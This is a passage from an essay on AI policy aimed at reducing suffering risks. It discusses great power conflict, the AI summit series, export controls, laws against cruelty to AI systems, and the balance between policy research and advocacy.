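A war between states with advanced AI could lead someone to carry out threats, and it could also bring worse people to power. The essay on fanaticism describes how nations at war arm dangerous allies, share technology in desperation and hire people too quickly to vet them. For example, the United States backed Islamist fighters against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and some of them later formed the Taliban. Klaus Fuchs passed nuclear designs to the Soviet Union despite the Manhattan Project's strong security.

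The essay also estimates, in what it calls a crude analysis, that more than 70 percent of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 took place during great power conflicts or resulted directly from them. This figure needs to be compared with the share of the period that great powers spent in conflict. If that share was 60 percent, about 60 percent of revolutions would be expected to occur during those conflicts by chance. Historians and political scientists already have the data to make this comparison, so it would be an inexpensive and useful project.

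International relations scholars have studied arms races and treaties for decades, and much of their work should transfer to AI. The main recent research concerns how countries could negotiate over AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the international AI summits had attracted more countries and had hosts arranged until 2028. But each host still sets the agenda, and the summits have no permanent secretariat, which limits their long-term influence on policy. The paper recommends a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that the growing public events don't crowd out work on the most advanced AI.

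Several nonprofits work on related proposals. The Safe AI Forum promotes US-China coordination on AI safety, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience develops ideas for international governance. Preventing war also reduces s-risks, but these groups have less reason to study how a war would be fought, including whether states could agree never to threaten to inflict suffering, as they have agreed to ban some weapons.

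This aim can conflict with the previous two. Export controls on advanced chips might keep AI away from a cruel regime, but they could also increase tension between the United States and China. Suppose a cruel regime with leading AI is five times as likely to cause an s-risk as a great power war is. Controls that reduce the chance of such a regime by 2 percentage points are then worthwhile unless they raise the chance of war by more than 10 points. World government raises a similar conflict, because it would end great power wars but nobody could stop it if it became cruel.

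### Legal protection for AI systems

A law could reduce suffering among AI systems by banning cruel treatment or requiring developers to take precautions when a system might be sentient. This aim has received less research than the other three. Longview's 2026 funding call covers legal frameworks, but the best-known arguments are still about whether AI systems should become legal persons.

A law can protect a being without granting it personhood. Many countries ban cruelty to animals without letting animals own property or vote. A similar law for AI would avoid most of what opponents of AI rights fear. It would also fit the British principle of human control because, unlike a right to continued existence, a ban on torturing an AI system would still let people switch it off.

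The essay on fanaticism proposes that a future constitution ban anyone from deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Because the ban is limited to deliberate acts, it would cover agential s-risks, such as a dictator's digital hell, but not incidental ones. To cover those, lawmakers would need a negligence rule, and courts would have to decide what a careful developer should have known.

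They would also have to decide which systems count as sentient, and there isn't enough evidence to settle that yet. A legislature could avoid the question by banning specific acts. For example, it could prohibit people from triggering pain-like states in AI systems for entertainment, as the programmer of the "AI torture chamber" did. Legal scholars could draft such a rule now, with help from AI researchers on how to define a pain-like state.

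Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI policy for Rethink Priorities, saw no way to solve the problem of digital sentience before AI transforms society, and set it aside along with AI-enabled coups. The Center for Reducing Suffering considers it an open question whether people should campaign for artificial minds yet. Dickens was more hopeful about training AI models to consider the welfare of animals, because some leading companies were already receptive. The same approach might work for AI welfare. Companies can change their own rules much faster than a parliament can pass a law, although they can also reverse those changes.

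### How much more policy research is needed

Dickens argues that policy research is already well covered compared with advocacy, the work of getting policies adopted. He cites an estimate that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate. The 2025 headcount described earlier gives a similar ratio, with about 206 people studying strategy or policy and 79 in advocacy. If returns are logarithmic and the two kinds of work are equally important and tractable, another advocate would add about three times as much as another researcher.

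Politics can also block a well-developed proposal. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, and another study would probably not have changed that. Dickens adds that research takes a long time to have an effect, and that a field which waits ten years for experts to agree may act too late. Althaus and Baumann consider promoting democracy valuable for keeping malevolent people out of power, but even that area looks rather crowded to them.

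The opposite view is that governments now ask for proposals faster than researchers can supply them. There is plenty of official interest. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and is setting up a cabinet committee on AI. At the 2025 G20 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact with human oversight and a ban on using AI for crime and terrorism, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. The United Nations has set up a dialogue on AI governance.

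The British government's AI Security Institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a letter quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, so a three-year research project started now will finish too late for these negotiations.

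However, a call for an agreement doesn't prove that researchers are failing to supply proposals. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the summits work. The summits lack a secretariat, for example, and more research won't create one. A list of questions that officials had asked researchers without getting a usable answer would be better evidence of a shortage, but nobody seems to have published one.

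Governments have not asked for research on s-risks either. Britain's four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None mentions AI systems that might suffer, but two could accommodate s-risk policies. Independent experts who check AI companies could also look for secret loyalties, and the 10 Downing Street statement calls for keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", which could include people inside a company or a government.

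Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different work. General AI governance has hundreds of researchers, but few people approach any of the four aims above with s-risks in mind. In 2027, negotiators could use a short, legally sound clause on who may control the most powerful systems, written by someone who knows how treaties work. Forethought's recommendations already contain most of the ideas for it. An s-risk donor could pay an international lawyer to write the clause for far less than a new research programme would cost. Longer studies could be reserved for questions whose answers would change the wording, such as whether anyone can reliably screen the people in control.
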